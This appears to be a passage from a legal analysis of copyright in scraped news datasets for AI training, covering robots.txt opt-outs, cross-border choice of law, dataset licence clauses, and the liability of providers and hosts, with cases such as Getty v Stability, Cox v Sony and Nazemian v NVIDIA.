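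The problem would shrink if opt-out signals specified a use instead of a crawler. Cornelißen mentions a joint robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. A publisher that adopts it gives everyone the same notice, including people who obtain its articles second-hand. The signal covers only training, so it would not restrict a chatbot that fetches articles to answer a question.

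Opt-outs written in ordinary prose are more open to dispute. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, most commentators thought such wording was not machine-readable when the first Hamburg court suggested that it was. Under Szpunar's test, which is whether current crawlers reliably understand the wording, more of these opt-outs would succeed as language models improve. The test still depends on a crawler visiting the site.

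Site-based signals also work poorly for wire stories. An agency's report may appear on many newspaper sites, only some of which block CCBot. Infini-News keeps duplicates, so a user who removes articles from the sites that block CCBot will still have the same text from the others. The agency may own the text but have no control over those sites' robots.txt files. The Hamburg appeal judges counted a picture agency's opt-out as Kneschke's own, but they did not have to decide what happens when some distributors opt out and others do not.

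Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, promise to respect paywalls and robots.txt when they crawl the web or have someone crawl it for them. An earlier draft also asked them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether third-party datasets had been crawled in line with robots.txt, but the final text omits that measure.

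A dataset provider could supply much of the missing information by adding two columns, one for each site's robots.txt rules at the time of the crawl and one for the rules at the latest release. Commercial users could then use these columns to filter the corpus, while researchers relying on Article 3 could ignore them.

### How many publishers have opted out

*Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, is the best-known measurement of opt-outs, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers about 14,000 web domains that supplied three large training datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. These include the domains that contributed the most text and a random sample of the rest. The study used the Wayback Machine to track changes in each domain's robots.txt and terms of service over several years.

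*Consent in Crisis* found that restrictions spread quickly between 2023 and 2024. By 2024, robots.txt fully restricted at least 5% of the tokens in C4, and at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. Many sites had terms that forbade what their robots.txt allowed.

C4 comes from an April 2019 crawl, so these percentages apply 2024 rules to text collected five years earlier. They show how much of C4 a developer would lose by crawling the same sites again. If later opt-outs bind later users, the percentages also show how much a new user of the existing C4 would have to leave out, but no court has decided whether such opt-outs are binding.

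Later counts suggest that blocking by news sites has become much more common:

| Measurement | Sites | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, end of 2023 | Widely used news sites in ten countries | 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers |
| *Is Misinformation More Open?*, May 2025 | Reputable news sites | About 60% blocked at least one AI crawler, up from 23% in September 2023 |
| BuzzStream, around the end of 2025 | 100 leading British and American news sites | 79% blocked at least one training crawler, and 75% blocked CCBot |

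The rows do not form a single trend, because each study counted different sites and crawlers. The BuzzStream figure is the most relevant to a corpus made from Common Crawl, but it covers only large publishers in two countries. Robots.txt files also don't show which publishers block crawlers outright. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for about a fifth of all sites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers since July 2025. Such a block is a technical barrier rather than an opt-out, so a developer that evades it also has a lawful access problem.

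Publishers' blocking of crawlers may have reduced the number of articles in Infini-News, a research corpus. Its monthly volume peaked at 18.1 million articles in November 2022 and dropped noticeably from around the middle of 2023. Articles collected since January 2024 average a little over 10 million a month. Lazzaroni and colleagues note that the drop coincided with many publishers excluding CCBot, after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023 and Google announced Google-Extended the following month.

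They do not claim that blocking caused the drop, because they did not compare each site's rules with its article counts. The peak came nine months before the GPTBot announcement, so part of the drop since then may have other causes, such as closed sites or changes to news feeds. Existing data could support a better test, which would find when each site first excluded CCBot and check whether its articles stop then while those from similar sites without the rule continue.

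If blocking explains much of the drop, the remaining articles are probably not a random selection. *Is Misinformation More Open?* found that only 9.1% of misinformation sites blocked any AI crawler. A researcher who used Infini-News to compare the amount of misinformation in 2020 and 2025 might therefore find an increase only because more of the reputable papers had left the corpus.

In 2025, the European Copyright Society asked for attention to how opt-outs affect the sources available under the research exception. Publishers cannot legally opt out of mining by universities, but Common Crawl obeys robots.txt for everyone. A publisher that excludes its crawler to keep articles from AI companies therefore also keeps them from researchers who depend on Common Crawl.

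## Which country's law governs each step

Europe's rules on lawful access and opt-outs apply to copying in Europe. A company that saves Infini-News to a computer in Virginia makes its copy under US law, which has no equivalent of the Article 4 opt-out. Dataset providers often tell each user to follow the law of their own jurisdiction, and Infini-News similarly makes users responsible for complying with applicable copyright law. This approach assumes that a user has one jurisdiction and can work out what its law requires. Many users are subject to the laws of several jurisdictions, and which ones can depend on where a rented computer is located.

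### Separate copyrights in each country

Each country's copyright law covers copying within that country, a principle lawyers call territoriality. A Guardian article, for example, is protected by British copyright in Britain and by Japanese copyright in Japan. According to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), a developer that trains a model outside Europe is therefore subject to the copyright rules where the training takes place, even if it later releases the model in Europe.

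Under the Berne Convention, which most countries have joined, each member must protect foreign authors as it protects its own, without requiring them to register. Article 5(2) adds that the extent of protection depends on the laws of the country "where protection is claimed", which could be read as the country where the owner sues. The EU's Rome II Regulation, which tells courts what law to apply to wrongs outside contract, is clearer. Under Article 8, courts apply the law of the country "for which" the owner claims protection. If a French newspaper sues in Vienna over copies made in London, the Austrian judges therefore apply British copyright law. The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU.

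Article 8 also prevents the parties from agreeing on a different law for the infringement. A dataset provider can choose Austrian law for its contract with users, but that choice does not put a download in Britain under Austrian copyright law.

US courts have reached a similar result through case law. In the leading case, the Kurier, a Russian-language weekly in New York, had copied about 500 articles from Russian newspapers and the news agency Itar-Tass. In 1998 a federal appeals court applied US law to the copying but used Russian law to decide who owned the articles. Under Russian law, the agency held the copyright in its reports, while newspaper reporters kept the copyright in theirs. Someone who wants permission to use a foreign article may therefore need to check foreign law to find out whom to ask.

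### The court and the law it applies

A court's jurisdiction (its power to hear a case) is separate from the question of which country's law it will apply. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court let Lucasfilm sue a British prop maker in England for infringing its US copyright by selling Star Wars helmets to Americans.

In the EU, the Brussels I bis Regulation generally lets a claimant sue where the defendant is based or where the harm occurred. In a 2013 case, a songwriter in Toulouse sued over CDs that an Austrian company had pressed and British companies had sold online. The EU's Court of Justice held that the French court could hear the case because people in France could reach the website, but could award compensation only for damage in France. By the same reasoning, a French newspaper could sue the University of Graz in France over harm there, or in Austria over harm everywhere. The university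 would still be subject to French copyright law if the newspaper sued in Austria.

### One corpus in several countries

Suppose a British university downloads Infini-News from Hugging Face, trains a language model on rented computers in the United States, and then offers the model to users in Japan and the EU.

| Act | Who performs it | Candidate law | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the articles from Common Crawl's archive | The Graz researchers | Austria | Research exception, section 42h |
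| Storing the files with the host | The Graz researchers and Hugging Face | United States, if the servers are there | Fair use |
| Offering the files to approved users | The Graz researchers and Hugging Face | Potentially every country with eligible users | Depends on the country; few research exceptions clearly cover it |
| Downloading to the campus | The British university | United Kingdom | Section 29A, for non-commercial research |
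| Copying to rented computers and training | The British university | United States, and the UK for any use of the campus copy | Fair use; section 29A for the campus copy |
| Offering the model in Japan | The British university | Japan | Article 30-4, if the model contains protected text |
| Offering the model in the EU | The British university | Each member state involved | None needed if the model contains no protected text |

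Offering a file is the hardest step to place in a particular country. Courts have resisted letting the server's location decide, which would allow a provider to choose its law by choosing a data centre. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice considered a database right claim over football statistics that a company had sent from servers in Germany and Austria to users in Britain. The court held that the act took place at least in Britain if the company had intended to target people there. In 2018 a US appeals court held a Polish broadcaster liable under US law for streaming programmes from Poland to American viewers.

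In Europe, a provider might come under a country's law without targeting that country. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* recalls an earlier television case in which Advocate General Szpunar suggested that making protected content accessible to people in the EU could be enough. On that view, Infini-News would come under the law of each EU country from which a researcher could get through the gate.

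The Anne Frank case concerns a scholarly edition of her manuscripts. Copyright in some of them has expired in Belgium but not in the Netherlands, so the publishers put the edition online and blocked Dutch visitors. They also asked other visitors to confirm that they were in a country where the text was free to use. Another Advocate General, Athanasios Rantos, advised the Court of Justice that effective blocking can keep such an edition from counting as an offer to the Dutch public, even if some readers get around the block. His advice relies on the blocking. Asking readers where they are would be a much weaker safeguard by itself, and a clause telling users to obey their own law is weaker still.

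Dataset owners could also restrict access by country, because Hugging Face lets them ask applicants where they are. If the Graz researchers rejected applicants from every country whose copyright exceptions do not clearly allow sharing, they would have few users left.

The download to the campus is simpler, because the copy is in Britain and British law applies to it. But researchers often skip that step. A scientist in Leeds can use a rented computer in Virginia to fetch the corpus directly from Hugging Face. No copy of the articles then reaches Britain, and US law probably governs the copying. If the scientist had first saved the files in Leeds, section 29A would have applied to that copy, and using it for anything other than non-commercial research would infringe British copyright. A university that later sold its model could therefore face a British claim over the campus copy, even if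 it did all the training in the United States.

Japan's broad exception covers copying in Japan, so the university cannot rely on it for training done in the United States. The exception matters for the finished model only if the weights contain protected text, and whether they do is also the main question in the EU. If a model has memorised articles, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, each download in Germany could make a new copy of those articles.

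The British university alone could be subject to British, American and Japanese law, as well as the laws of up to 27 EU states. It would need a defence in every country where it had copied or offered protected text. A publisher can choose which countries to claim protection for, and leave out those where the university's defence is strong. The university would probably take the law of "your jurisdiction" to mean British law, which is only one of the laws that could apply.

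### Training in one country, lawsuits in another

For commercial AI training, Rome II points first to the law of the country where the training took place (Poesen, 2025, *Which Country’s Copyright Law Governs the Training and Development of Generative AI*). A rights holder that relies on another country's copyright can lose before the court considers a copyright exception.

This happened to much of Getty Images' case against Stability AI in London. Getty claimed that Stability had copied its photographs in Britain while developing the image generator Stable Diffusion. Bird & Bird's *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims* recounts that Getty asked the court to infer this from facts such as Stability's UK registration and its developers in the UK. The inference was strong enough to survive Stability's attempt in 2023 to end that part of the case early, but Getty eventually accepted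 that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim. Getty also dropped its database right claim, which depended on the same acts, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

A developer's staff, registered office and training computers can all be in different countries. Publishers may not learn where the computers were until a lawsuit is well under way, so they can spend years on a claim under a law that turns out not to apply.

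Getty still had an argument that did not require any copying in the UK. British law prohibits importing an "infringing copy" for business purposes if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is one. An article made abroad can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have been an infringement (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

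In November 2025, the High Court rejected the argument that the model was an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the photographs (Smith, 2025, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). But the judge also held that an infringing copy can be intangible, as D Young & Co's *The future of AI and copyright law* notes. Getty obtained permission to appeal and took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. A key question in the appeal is whether a model must contain an actual copy of a work to count as an infringing copy, according to Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

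If it does not, training abroad would give developers much less protection in Britain. Judges would have to decide whether the training would have been lawful if it had taken place there. Section 29A would not cover training a commercial model on news articles.

The High Court's reasoning may already put users of news datasets at legal risk. A court could not clear Infini-News on the ground that it stores no copies, as it could a model, because the corpus contains the articles in full. If an intangible file can be an infringing copy, and if downloading it from abroad counts as importing it, a British user might infringe by downloading the corpus, provided they knew or had reason to believe that the copy was infringing. The dataset card provides some of that knowledge by stating that the publishers still own the articles. However, a court might accept that the university made the corpus lawfully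 for research, or that section 29A covers the user's own download. Getty's case did not settle these questions because it concerned a model.

The EU's highest court is considering this issue in *Like Company v Google*. At the hearing, Google accepted that Hungarian law applied but argued that it did not cover training done in other countries, so the judges should analyse each act separately. Guadamuz (2026) reports this argument in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* and criticises some of Szpunar's questions at the hearing.

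Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, also treats training outside the EU separately from chatbot answers. He considers it a hypothetical question whether EU copyright can protect against foreign training, and discusses it only provisionally. He concludes more firmly that the EU may regulate a chatbot's use of press articles without breaching territoriality. The place of training matters much less when a chatbot retrieves an article and summarises it for someone in Hungary. EU legislators have also tried to reach training abroad through the AI Act, but Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, finds that this creates legal uncertainty because copyright is territorial.

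#### Canada and India

Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, Postmedia and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, sued OpenAI in Ontario for copyright infringement, unjust enrichment and breach of contract. According to JD Supra's *No Office, No Problem*, OpenAI argued, among other things, that the Ontario court had no jurisdiction because the alleged infringements took place outside Canada.

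In November 2025 Justice Kimmel rejected that argument and allowed the case to continue against six OpenAI companies. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, an account by the publishers' lawyers, Lenczner Slaght, lists the six. But Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, points out that she did not decide whether the alleged copying came within the territorial scope of Canada's Copyright Act. The publishers could therefore get a trial in Ontario and still lose their copyright claim on the ground that OpenAI copied the articles in the United States.

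JD Supra takes the ruling as a sign that Canadian courts are increasingly ready to hold foreign companies accountable for effects in Canada. That is a reasonable reading of the decision on jurisdiction, but it reveals little about liability. The publishers' better argument on liability comes from a 2004 ruling on internet music, in which Canada's Supreme Court held that the Copyright Act can cover online communications with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. That test is easier to apply to a chatbot answering someone in Toronto than to copying in an American data centre. The contract claim may be easier too, because someone in any country can break a promise not to scrape a site.

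On 13 November 2026, the Ontario Court of Appeal released a decision on jurisdiction that is more recent than Kimmel's ruling. Eleven days later, Sookman reports, the Federal Court struck out the statement of claim in *Clare v. Meta Platforms*, a proposed class action over AI training. Canadian claimants cannot assume that such claims will reach trial.

In 2024, the Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court, alleging that the company had used its reports without permission. That November, the court included jurisdiction among the issues to be decided because OpenAI's servers were in the United States. India's Copyright Act lets an owner sue where it does business, which helps ANI bring the case in Delhi. As in Canada, this does not settle whether copying on an American server infringes Indian copyright.

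### Whether users can do the legal work

Kimmel postponed deciding how far Canadian copyright law reaches, and Getty's lawyers pursued a training claim for more than two years before dropping it. A doctoral student who wants to download a news corpus has far less guidance than they had. Two datasets described in 2026 papers come with providers' notes that leave the student to work out the law.

Naver-News-KO contains 27,400 articles from 81 outlets, with summaries, collected from the Korean news portal Naver over ten days in July 2022. Hugging Face counts about 33,000 downloads a month. In *Naver-News-KO*, Kim (2026) applies the Apache 2.0 licence only to the packaging, accepts that the news outlets own the text, gives no assurance that they have authorised its redistribution, and limits the dataset to non-commercial research. He recommends that downstream projects share links and a script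 that fetches the articles again. But a table comparing Korean datasets in the same paper marks Naver-News-KO as redistributable under Apache 2.0.

Kim also writes that Korean law does not recognise "US-style fair use" and permits only a narrower fair-dealing clause, Article 35-5 of the Copyright Act. Kim cites the right article, but the description is mostly wrong. Fair dealing, as in British law, protects a fixed list of purposes. Korea added a general fair use provision in 2011, after a trade agreement with the United States, and in 2016 removed the purposes it listed as examples. Under Article 35-5, courts must now consider four factors that closely follow the American ones: the purpose and character of the use, the type of work, the amount taken and the effect on the market.

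Calling Korean fair use "narrower" is easier to defend, because Article 35-5 also requires that the use not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the author's legitimate interests. Korean courts have decided far fewer fair use cases than American courts, so outcomes are harder to predict. But a Korean student who relied on Kim's description might give up a defence that the law provides.

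Even a correct account of Korean law would help only with copying in Korea. A student in Lyon who downloads Naver-News-KO makes a copy under French law, and Hugging Face's copy may be subject to American law. Kim chose to explain Korean law and misdescribed one article of the statute, which is understandable for a computer scientist writing about language data. His mistake also shows how hard the user-responsibility clause is to follow, since users have to get their own country's law right without any explanation.

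The second dataset contains only newspapers published before 1931, whose copyright has expired in the US, where the dataset was released. In *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline*, a project of Harvard's Institutional Data Initiative and Boston Public Library, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2026) extracted 16.3 billion tokens of text from 1,473,635 scanned newspaper pages. They warn that some material may still be protected abroad, and make users "solely responsible for making independent legal assessments" of how and where they use it.

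The warning is accurate, but complying with it is very difficult. A 25-year-old reporter who signed an article in a Boston newspaper in 1930 might have died in 1985, so the usual EU term of seventy years after death would run until 2055. For American works by authors who were not EU citizens, EU countries generally shorten this term to end when US copyright expires. Germany is an exception because, under an 1892 treaty with the United States, it gives American works the full German term. The article could therefore be out of copyright in France but still protected in Germany.

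The author's nationality also matters. A story by Agatha Christie, who died in 1976, in a 1928 Boston newspaper would be free to copy in the United States but protected in Britain until the end of 2046. An unsigned news report from the same page would generally be free to copy in both countries.

To determine whether each signed piece is still in copyright, a German user would have to identify who wrote it and when that person died. The dataset divides the pages into 83.1 million items. Cargnelutti and colleagues used software to pick out names in them, which might help to find bylines, but a byline does not include a date of death. They determined copyright status from library records for whole issues, which was enough under American law but is not enough under German law.

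Cargnelutti and colleagues call the risk "relatively low", and they are probably right, because most of these articles are nearly a century old or older and few heirs are likely to sue over them. They also did the main part of the legal work by selecting issues that are in the public domain in the United States, and they ask rights holders to report mistakes. Users still face a small risk in some countries. The equivalent clause for Infini-News leaves users in almost every country to settle the main legal question, whether they may copy recent articles at all.

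Better notes from providers would make users' work easier. A provider could state where it made its copies, which exception it relied on there, where the host stores the files and which countries' laws it has checked. Users would still have to assess their own copying, but they would not have to work out what the provider had done, and they would know which countries' laws had not been checked.

### Making research corpora legal across borders

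International research teams that cannot lawfully send a corpus to colleagues abroad have the best case for reform. The EU has already solved a similar problem for teaching. Article 5 of the 2019 copyright directive provides an exception for digital teaching materials that schools and universities share through a secure network. Use under this exception counts as taking place only in the member state where the school or university is established. A lecturer at a Vienna university with students in Prague therefore has to follow only Austria's teaching exception.

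The research exception in Article 3 has no such rule. If legislators added one and extended the exception to sharing, the Graz researchers could send a corpus to a partner in another member state under Austrian law alone. Publishers could object that the most permissive country would then set the standard for every member state. Legislators could limit that effect by agreeing on common conditions for sharing, such as named partners and secure storage. But those conditions would not cover an open call to researchers anywhere, and an EU directive cannot make the copy lawful in Britain or Japan.

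A treaty could go further and let universities in different countries exchange research corpora. The Marrakesh Treaty of 2013 does something similar for blind readers. It requires its members to allow copies of books in formats that blind people can use, and lets approved organisations send them to other member countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization's copyright committee has discussed exceptions for education and research for more than a decade. In 2023 it adopted a work programme, proposed by African countries, that includes cross-border uses.

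Publishers have reason to resist the comparison with the Marrakesh Treaty. The treaty addressed a market that served blind readers very badly, whereas news companies already sell archives for computer analysis, so a university that sends a full news corpus abroad may replace a sale. Researchers can answer that those archives are expensive and make published results hard to check. That argument supports sharing among people who work on or verify the same study, but it is weaker for supplying articles to anyone with an academic email address.

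Other reformers have tried to reduce the number of laws that a court must apply. The CLIP Principles, which a group of European scholars published in 2011, would let a court apply the law of the country most closely connected with an infringement that takes place everywhere at once, such as an online offer. Either side could still show that a particular country's law differed in an essential respect. Austrian law would plausibly govern the offer of Infini-News, since the researchers built the corpus and set its conditions in Austria. A publisher in a stricter country would then have to prove why its own law should still count, which reduces the control that territoriality gives owners. The rule would also help only after someone had sued, and each user's download would remain a separate act in that user's country.

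An exception that works across borders would also need to cover changes of purpose. If the British university receives a corpus for research under Austrian rules and later sells a model trained on it, both countries may want to decide whether the sale is allowed. A treaty could keep the original restriction in force wherever the files go, but most of the news text already online came from providers who never had the publishers' permission to set one.

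## Whether a provider can pass responsibility to users

Most scraped news datasets still reach users without the publishers' permission, and providers often add a sentence that makes users responsible for obeying copyright law. Such a sentence can have three meanings:

1. a reminder that users answer for their own copying;
2. a disclaimer, under which the provider does not answer for compiling the dataset and offering it to others;
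3. an indemnity, under which users must repay the provider if a publisher wins money from it.

In every country, users must comply with the law whether or not a dataset's terms remind them to. The provider's disclaimer and indemnity do not follow from that duty, because the provider and the user can each infringe the same copyright. If a printer pirates a novel and a shop sells the copies, the printer is liable for printing them and the shop for selling them.

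A disclaimer has no effect on publishers, who never agreed to it, but it can protect the provider against claims from users. If a newspaper sues a researcher who downloaded a free dataset, the researcher will find it hard to recover the cost from a provider that promised nothing. Kim, for example, explicitly gives no assurance that the news outlets authorised the redistribution of Naver-News-KO.

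An indemnity must be clearly worded. The Infini-News clause makes users responsible for compliance, but this does not amount to a promise to pay the university's legal bills. Common Crawl's terms of use explicitly require users to "indemnify, defend and hold harmless" the organisation and its staff against damages, fines and reasonable legal fees.

Even a clear indemnity from users does not stop a publisher from suing the provider. The provider has to pay first and then recover the money from users, who may be unable to pay. It also has to connect the loss to a particular user, which is difficult if the publisher won because the provider put the articles online. Courts tend to read indemnities narrowly when the protected party's own wrongdoing caused the loss. State law also prevents many American public universities from agreeing to open-ended indemnities.

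### The provider's own acts

The Graz researchers copied articles when they extracted the text, built the search index and uploaded the files, and they now offer the articles to approved users. They need a defence for each of these acts. The offer could infringe even if every approved user obeyed the law, because the right of making available covers the offer itself.

Infringement usually does not depend on fault. A provider that wrongly believes a release is fair use has still infringed, although that belief can affect how much it has to pay. US courts can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Owners can claim these damages only for works they registered in time. Infini-News contains roughly 300 million American articles. If publishers had registered only 10,000 of these in time, and each counted as a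 separate work, the minimum award would be $7.5 million.

A US court must waive statutory damages if an employee of a non-profit educational institution, such as a university, had reasonable grounds to believe that the copying was fair use. The rule covers reproducing a work but does not mention distributing it, so it protects staff better when they build a corpus than when they release it.

In the EU, a court can order an infringer to stop regardless of fault, but damages depend on whether the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. The Graz researchers could not claim they were unaware that publishers owned the text, because they acknowledge this on the dataset card. They could still argue that they reasonably believed a research exception applied.

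### Liability for what users do

Secondary liability is responsibility for an infringement that someone else commits. It requires an actual infringement, so if a company's training on a corpus is fair use, the provider is not secondarily liable for that training.

The US Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement, the most common form of secondary liability, on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers sharing music files. Over two years, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. All nine justices voted to reverse the judgment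 against Cox (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*).

For more than fifty years, lower courts had held people liable if they knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Seven of the justices adopted a narrower test. The provider of a service is liable only if it intended people to use the service to infringe, and a copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

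- The provider induced the infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts.
- The provider tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

A provider is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

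If a university releases a corpus for academic research, forbids commercial use and later learns that a company has trained a product on it, the university would probably not be liable for the company's training under the *Cox* test. Its terms would also help to show that it did not encourage the training, since the Court counted Cox's warnings and suspensions in Cox's favour. A provider that advertised the same corpus for training commercial chatbots would have a weaker case.

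The question of lawful use is harder for a news corpus than for an internet connection, because most internet traffic is lawful but everyone who downloads the corpus copies other people's articles. The corpus has substantial lawful uses in the United States only if courts accept that at least some of those downloads are fair use. Otherwise, a publisher could argue that the dataset was tailored to infringement.

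*Cox* also does not help a provider defend against claims about copies the provider makes itself, because Cox supplied the connections over which its subscribers shared files, whereas a dataset provider chooses, copies and distributes the articles.

### Helping others obtain a dataset

In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, three authors allege that NVIDIA trained language models on pirated copies of their books and helped customers obtain the same material. The books were allegedly in The Pile, a large collection of training text, one part of which contained about 196,640 books. NVIDIA's software for building models included scripts that could download The Pile and prepare it for training.

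NVIDIA (2026) argued in a court filing that the download function was optional, that users had to edit a script to enable it, and that nobody alleged it had marketed the software for obtaining copyrighted works. On 5 May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar let the contributory claim continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), he held that advertising is only one example of inducement, and that writing and distributing code to fetch the files could be another. He also accepted that the scripts could meet the other half of the *Cox* test, because the authors alleged that they served only to speed up infringement.

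Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) stresses that the judge had to assume the authors' allegations were true. NVIDIA may still show that the scripts had lawful uses or that The Pile did not contain these books. The ruling matters for news datasets because providers are usually advised to share links and a script instead of distributing the articles themselves. Sharing a script could still lead to a claim for helping others copy. A script that fetches open news pages is easier to defend than one that fetches a pirate library, since many researchers could run it lawfully. A script that collected subscriber-only articles would be much closer to the one NVIDIA allegedly supplied.

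Judge Tigar dismissed another claim, for vicarious liability, but allowed the authors to try again. Vicarious liability requires the right and ability to supervise an infringement and a direct financial interest in it. The authors had shown that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, but not that it could stop people from obtaining The Pile elsewhere or that access to The Pile drew customers to NVIDIA.

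Gating access can count against a provider here, because the owner of a gated dataset on Hugging Face can reject applicants and withdraw access at any time. That kind of control was missing in NVIDIA's case. A university that gives its corpus away would still have a good defense because it earns nothing from a user's infringement, but a provider that charged for access might not.

### The host's position

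Hugging Face stores the Infini-News files on behalf of the researchers who uploaded them. Section 512 of the DMCA, the US takedown law, protects hosts in that position from damages if they follow a set procedure:

1. A copyright owner sends the host a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy.
2. The host promptly removes the copy or disables access to it, and tells the uploader.
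3. The uploader can send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner has gone to court.

The host must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. It must remove material once it knows the material is infringing, and it must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It does not have to search for infringing files. Courts have required knowledge of specific infringing material, so Hugging Face does not lose its protection merely because it knows that some of the datasets it hosts contain news.

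The takedown procedure suits a single photograph better than a news corpus. A newspaper's articles may be scattered across thousands of the 48,978 Infini-News files, and the host cannot easily pick them out. It would probably disable the whole dataset, so one publisher among thousands could block access to everyone's articles until the researchers produced a new version. A counter-notice could get the files restored, but an uploader outside the United States must accept the jurisdiction of an American federal court to file one. The Graz researchers would have to agree to be sued there, which is unattractive to a European university.

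Ochoa expects hosts to keep responding to takedown notices after *Cox*, because the ruling concerned only contributory infringement. A host with infringing files on its own servers can face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which requires knowledge or intent. The DMCA protects it against both. Six days after the *Cox* ruling, a California court allowed a photographer's claims against Twitter to continue. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices, and the court contrasted that alleged conduct with Cox's attempts to discourage infringement.

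The EU's Digital Services Act also protects hosts that do not know about illegal content and act promptly once they do. It applies to American companies that serve users in the EU. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. A notice about a full copy of the Guardian's website under an open software licence might meet that standard. One about Infini-News probably would not, because the host would first have to decide whether a research exception permits the release. The American procedure does not require that judgment, so even a French or German newspaper might prefer to send Hugging Face a DMCA notice.

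In Europe, courts can order a host to remove material even if it does not owe damages. A host's knowledge also matters more under EU law than under *Cox*. In a 2021 ruling on YouTube and the file host Uploaded, the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform can itself infringe if it knows about a specific illegal copy and fails to remove it promptly.

Neither law extends the host's protection to the researchers, because they are the users who uploaded the material. Removing a dataset stops further downloads but does not cancel a publisher's claim for the months when the articles were available.

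### The case for the clause

Common Crawl (2024) gives the most developed defence of making users responsible, in its response to a British government consultation on copyright and AI. It distinguishes the "point of ingestion", where someone collects and archives pages, from the "point of application", where someone uses them. It argues that the law should protect collection and archiving and hold users responsible for compliance, including with publishers' opt-outs from AI training.

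The practical argument for passing responsibility to users is good. Common Crawl points to research on machine translation, public health and misinformation, and to more than 10,000 academic papers that cite its archive. Using the same newspaper page may be lawful for a linguist in Graz and unlawful for a company in Munich, and the provider cannot know what each user will do with it, or where. If providers had to leave out every page that someone might misuse, they would have almost nothing to share.

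A gate strengthens this argument, because a court could order the provider to give a publisher the list of people who accepted the conditions.

Telling users about the legal position also makes it harder for them to plead ignorance later. In September 2025 Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of every legal opt-out request it had received because, it said, many of its users were unaware of them. A developer that now trains on pages from a listed site cannot easily say it did not know. In the United States a court can lower statutory damages to $200 per work for an infringer who had no reason to suspect infringement, and a clear warning removes that possibility. The warning therefore helps publishers and careful users but leaves careless users worse off.

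Making users responsible for their own compliance does not give the provider a defence for its own copying. Common Crawl asks for one separately in its submission, where it supports a new exception for text and data mining and says that the right to crawl and archive public pages "must be protected". It could not rely on users' responsibility alone, because an archive makes its copies before anyone uses them.

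### The Common Crawl dispute

Common Crawl has relied on its users to follow the law for most of its existence. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, said in a 2012 interview that everything was fine as long as people respected the copyright in the data, according to a passage from *The Atlantic* reproduced in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work*. Common Crawl's terms prohibit illegal use of the crawl data. Replying for the organisation on its mailing list, Sebastian (2018) wrote that commercial use "is not excluded" if users followed the terms and the law.

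In 2023, publishers began asking for their articles to be removed from Common Crawl. The New York Times sent Common Crawl a removal notice that July. *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, published by PPC Land, reports that the Times counted at least 16 million unique records from its websites in Common Crawl's data when it sued OpenAI at the end of the year. In November 2023, a Times spokesperson said the newspaper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Common Crawl also confirmed a removal request from the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, reports that about half of the Danish material was gone more than six months after the request.

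In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl's archive still contained articles from the Times and the Danish publishers. The Times then said it understood that Common Crawl had deleted most Times content and was still working on the rest. Reisner also found that Common Crawl's public search tool gave misleading results for some sites, and that the organisation had not modified its stored archives since 2016, according to CCStartup.

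Common Crawl's executive director replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied that the organisation had lied to publishers and said that nobody there had ever called removal instantaneous or complete. He explained that the archive consists of WARC files in an "immutable" format, which Common Crawl cannot edit without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public tools. A "no captures" search result therefore reflects how Common Crawl builds the search index and does not prove that the pages are gone from the archive.

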